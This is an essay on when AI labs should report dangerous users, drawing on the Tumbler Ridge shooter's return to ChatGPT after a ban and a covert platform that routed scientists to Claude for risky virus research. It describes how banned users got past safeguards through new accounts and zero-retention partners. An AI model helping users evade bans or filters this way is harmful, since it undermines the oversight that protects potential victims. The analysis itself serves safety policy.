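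Outsiders can't read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to judge whether OpenAI should have reported the shooter to the police. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company had refused to give the messages to British Columbia, which sued it on 21 September. The province claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but the call would have come eight months before the attack, and its effect would have depended on what the police already knew and what they could legally do.

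The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her second account, which the company found only after her name became public. O'Leary doesn't explain how the name led to the account. If the shooter had registered both accounts under the same name, a simple comparison might have connected them months earlier. A Mother Jones journalist has asked whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account, and as of late September the company hadn't answered (Vennavally-Rao (2026), *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). OpenAI says it wasn't aware of the account before the shooting, but its systems could have flagged the account without anyone reviewing it.

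OpenAI has since loosened its rule. O'Leary says the criteria now allow for users who may be dangerous even though they don't discuss a target, a method or a time, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI would now report the account it banned in June 2025. But its public wording has hardly changed, and in April 2026 it still said that it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk". Users can't tell from that wording what OpenAI will report, because it used almost the same words when it didn't report that account.

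O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months earlier. If the new criteria were in use before 10 February, a review of old bans might have led OpenAI to report this account in time. A lab that changes its criteria should recheck at least the most serious cases it decided under the old ones.

### The research platform

Anthropic's case from May 2026 involved a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude, and nobody had threatened anyone. Anthropic's filter had already blocked a grant application for virus research, but the company still investigated because the work could have made the virus more dangerous and was due to take place at a military research institute. The same work could also have helped to develop vaccines or treatments.

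Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected labs and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the platform's traffic. It also told government authorities, but doesn't say which governments. The authorities where the scientists worked would have been a poor choice because a state was sponsoring the grant. Another government can't easily arrest anyone, but it can raise the research through diplomatic channels, restrict exports of equipment or watch for related work elsewhere.

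The operator was back within days of the bans and was soon developing the platform through new subscriptions. The scientists also kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention agreements. They continued their research and used Claude to help edit some of the results, from which Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

These two cases show why a lab shouldn't treat a ban as the end of a serious case, though they can't show how long bans usually last. Governments and other labs already knew about the platform when it came back, but nobody outside OpenAI had been warned about the Tumbler Ridge shooter by the time the shooter returned, and OpenAI itself didn't notice the return.

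### Who needs to know what

Intelligence agencies try to settle such questions before a case arises. They keep lists of what each official or organisation needs to know, so that an analyst who finds something urgent doesn't have to work out whom to call. US agencies also have a duty to warn. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, an agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The agency can waive this duty in several cases, such as when a warning would unduly endanger its sources or methods.

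Analysts can often avoid that conflict by writing a "tear-line" version of a report, which contains the information the recipient needs to act but leaves out how the agency obtained it. The table suggests how a lab could do the same.

| Situation | Who needs to know | What they need | What the lab can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user seems likely to attack people | Police where the user lives | The user's identity and location, the relevant messages, and the lab's doubts | Unrelated conversations |
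| A user has broken into a company | The company's security team | Which systems and passwords the attacker has | How the lab noticed |
| Research could help someone make a weapon | Officials who specialise in the subject, in a country the lab trusts | The institution and the nature of the work | The names of junior staff |
| A banned user may move to another lab | The other lab's investigators | Account details and an expiry date | Most of the user's messages |

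How a lab delivers a warning also matters. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 copied its victims' mailboxes, so it might have read an emailed warning before the victim did. A phone call to a number from a public directory would be safer. Dissidents under government surveillance may need the same care, and a lab could ask a human rights group they already trust to contact them.

Any warning can cause the lab to lose sight of the attacker, who may notice that a victim has changed a password and move to another model. Waiting may reveal more victims, but the lab then has to justify letting an attack continue on its own service, which a security firm watching someone else's server doesn't have to do. A short delay may be reasonable when the likely loss is data that the attacker has already copied, but it is much harder to defend when someone may die.

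If a lab suspects that a user is a killer, it should save the conversations and call the police before it bans the account. The user could infer from a ban that somebody has noticed, and the police may prefer to reach the user before that happens. If the police can't respond quickly, the lab can stop the model from helping the user with anything violent in the meantime.

### Four tests for a report

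A lab could judge each case by how severe, credible and imminent the threat is, and whether it has an identified target. The table applies these tests to what each lab knew when it first banned the accounts.

| Test | Question | Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | Research platform, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad would the harm be? | Several deaths | Possibly many deaths, if someone misused the research |
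| Credibility | Does the user seem willing and able to cause it? | Disputed | Able to do the research, but no evidence of intent to harm |
| Imminence | Could it happen within days? | OpenAI saw no sign that it would | No |
| Identified target | Is there a particular person or place to protect? | None made public | None |

A lab that required all four criteria would have reported neither case, while one that required only severity would have reported both, as well as many people writing crime novels.

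The Tumbler Ridge case casts most doubt on the requirement that a threat be imminent. The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was about to happen in June 2025. If so, the rule was at fault, because someone can be dangerous for months without having chosen a day to attack. Imminence is more useful for deciding how quickly to act than whether to report. If a user says they are on their way to attack a school, the lab should call emergency services. It can report a less immediate threat to a police unit that assesses potential attackers.

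The lack of a named target is also a weak reason not to report a user. A user who fantasises about shooting classmates may never name the school, but in a small town the police could probably guess which one. Knowing the target helps a lab decide whom to warn besides the police.

Whether a lab makes a report at all then depends on severity and credibility. Credibility is harder to judge. A threat is more credible if the user has taken steps outside the conversation, such as buying equipment or visiting a place, or has returned to the same plan over several weeks. If trained reviewers still disagree, as OpenAI's staff apparently did, the lab could remove the user's name and show the messages to an outside specialist in threat assessment the same day. It should also record who made the final decision and why. OpenAI denied the claim about its public relations team, but with such a record it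 might have been able to answer with a document.

By these tests, Anthropic was right to tell governments and other labs about the research platform without publicly accusing the scientists. The potential harm was severe and the research was real, but there was no known plan to hurt anyone. Government specialists can combine Anthropic's findings with what they know about the institute. Stated intent would be a poor guide because, as Anthropic points out, sophisticated actors hide their intentions, and some scientists may not know what their work is for.

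### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition, so a user being about to attack someone does not by itself trigger it.

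That definition excludes most misuse. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", the category a user's misuse would normally have to fall under. The law requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

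The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed or wounded 35 people, and conversations about a shooting aren't on the list, so SB 53 wouldn't have required a report even after the attack. Help with biological weapons is on the list, but the research platform had caused no known harm.

New York's RAISE Act won't change much about when labs report users. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Davis Polk says the amendments bring the Act closer to California's law, and both are about catastrophic harm.

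The European Union's rules are broader. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act calls on developers to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission and national authorities. Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to even one death. A killing that a user in the EU planned with a chatbot's help might count, provided regulators accepted that the chatbot's answers had contributed to the death, but the lab would have nothing to report until someone had died.

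A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to a duty to call the police. Under it, services that host users' content must tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if it hasn't happened yet. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

After the shooting, Canadian ministers told OpenAI they would legislate if it didn't change its practices. The Government of Canada (2026) introduced a bill in June that sets safety requirements for chatbots and creates a regulator to enforce them. Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the bill doesn't require companies to report violent content to the police, although British Columbia had asked for this. The federal government plans guidelines instead.

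Courts might create a duty to report dangerous users before legislators do. In 1976, California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. An AI company isn't a therapist, and its reviewers usually know much less about a user than a therapist knows about a patient. The lawyer Kyla Lee writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the legal theory behind the province's case is new and the obstacles are real. For now, labs mostly decide for themselves whether to report a user like the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

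### False accusations

Very few people who talk about violence go on to commit it, so even careful reviewers will report many harmless users. Suppose a lab's filters flag 10,000 users a year for violent content, and ten of them are planning attacks. Reviewers using a strict rule report eight of the ten, along with 1 per cent of the others, or about 100 people. Using a looser rule, they report nine of the ten and 5 per cent of the others, or about 500 people. With the looser rule, reviewers report one more attacker and about 400 more harmless users. These figures are invented, but any lab with hundreds of millions of users faces a similar choice.

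Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, says that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (The Canadian Press, 2026). The same problem would arise in biology. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Whether 400 extra reports are too many depends on what happens to the people in them. An officer who checks the name against earlier calls and firearms records may be able to close the case without a visit. That check is also the best argument for reporting more cases, because the police can see facts that a lab can't, such as whether the author of a worrying conversation has just bought a gun. But a frightening report could send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a thriller or whose account had been stolen. A lab should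 therefore include the innocent explanations it considered and say whether it has confirmed who was typing. It should also ask the police how its reports turned out, since it can't otherwise learn its error rate.

### Private conversations

People tell chatbots things they would never post in public. The Logic notes that regulating chatbots would involve much more intimate material than regulating social media. Canada's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that simply making companies monitor private conversations and report them to the police would raise serious concerns about privacy and constitutional rights. It wants regulators to examine how companies design their models and safeguards. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) also objects to using Canada's proposed online harms law to push for more reporting.

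Labs already scan conversations, and their staff read some of the ones that filters flag. OpenAI's reviewers had already read the shooter's messages when they had to decide whether to tell the police, so a referral would have shared information with the police without any extra surveillance. A legal duty to report could still lead to more scanning. If the law punished labs for missing a threat but not for reporting an innocent person, they would search more widely and report anything doubtful. Some users who are thinking about violence might also stop talking about it to a chatbot that could have urged them to get help.

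US law on child sexual abuse material offers a way to limit this, because it requires companies to report apparent cases they find but not to search for them. A similar duty to report credible threats to life would have applied to OpenAI in June 2025 if its reviewers believed the threat, and it wouldn't have required OpenAI to scan more conversations. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are those who profit from them. An independent auditor could read samples of the cases a lab reported and those it didn't, and publish how often it disagreed with the lab's decisions.

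### Requests from repressive governments

A lab that reports users to the police in Canada will find it harder to refuse to do the same in countries where the police arrest critics. In 2004, Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the account of Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a government censorship order to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Someone's conversations with a chatbot could reveal far more than their email account, including drafts they never sent.

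Some governments describe peaceful protest as terrorism, so they could easily exploit a rule that refers only to "threats" or "extremism". A lab can limit its reports to plans to kill or seriously injure people, whatever the local law calls them, and have its own reviewers decide whether a case qualifies. It can handle government demands for user records separately, through its lawyers, and publish the number of reports and demands by country.

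These limits won't protect everyone, because a lab with staff or offices in a country may have to obey its courts, and a government can disguise a political case as a violent one. If a user in such a country seems about to kill someone, the lab may have to choose between reporting the user to police it doesn't trust and saying nothing. It could also warn the intended victim directly, which might save a life without giving the government the user's name.
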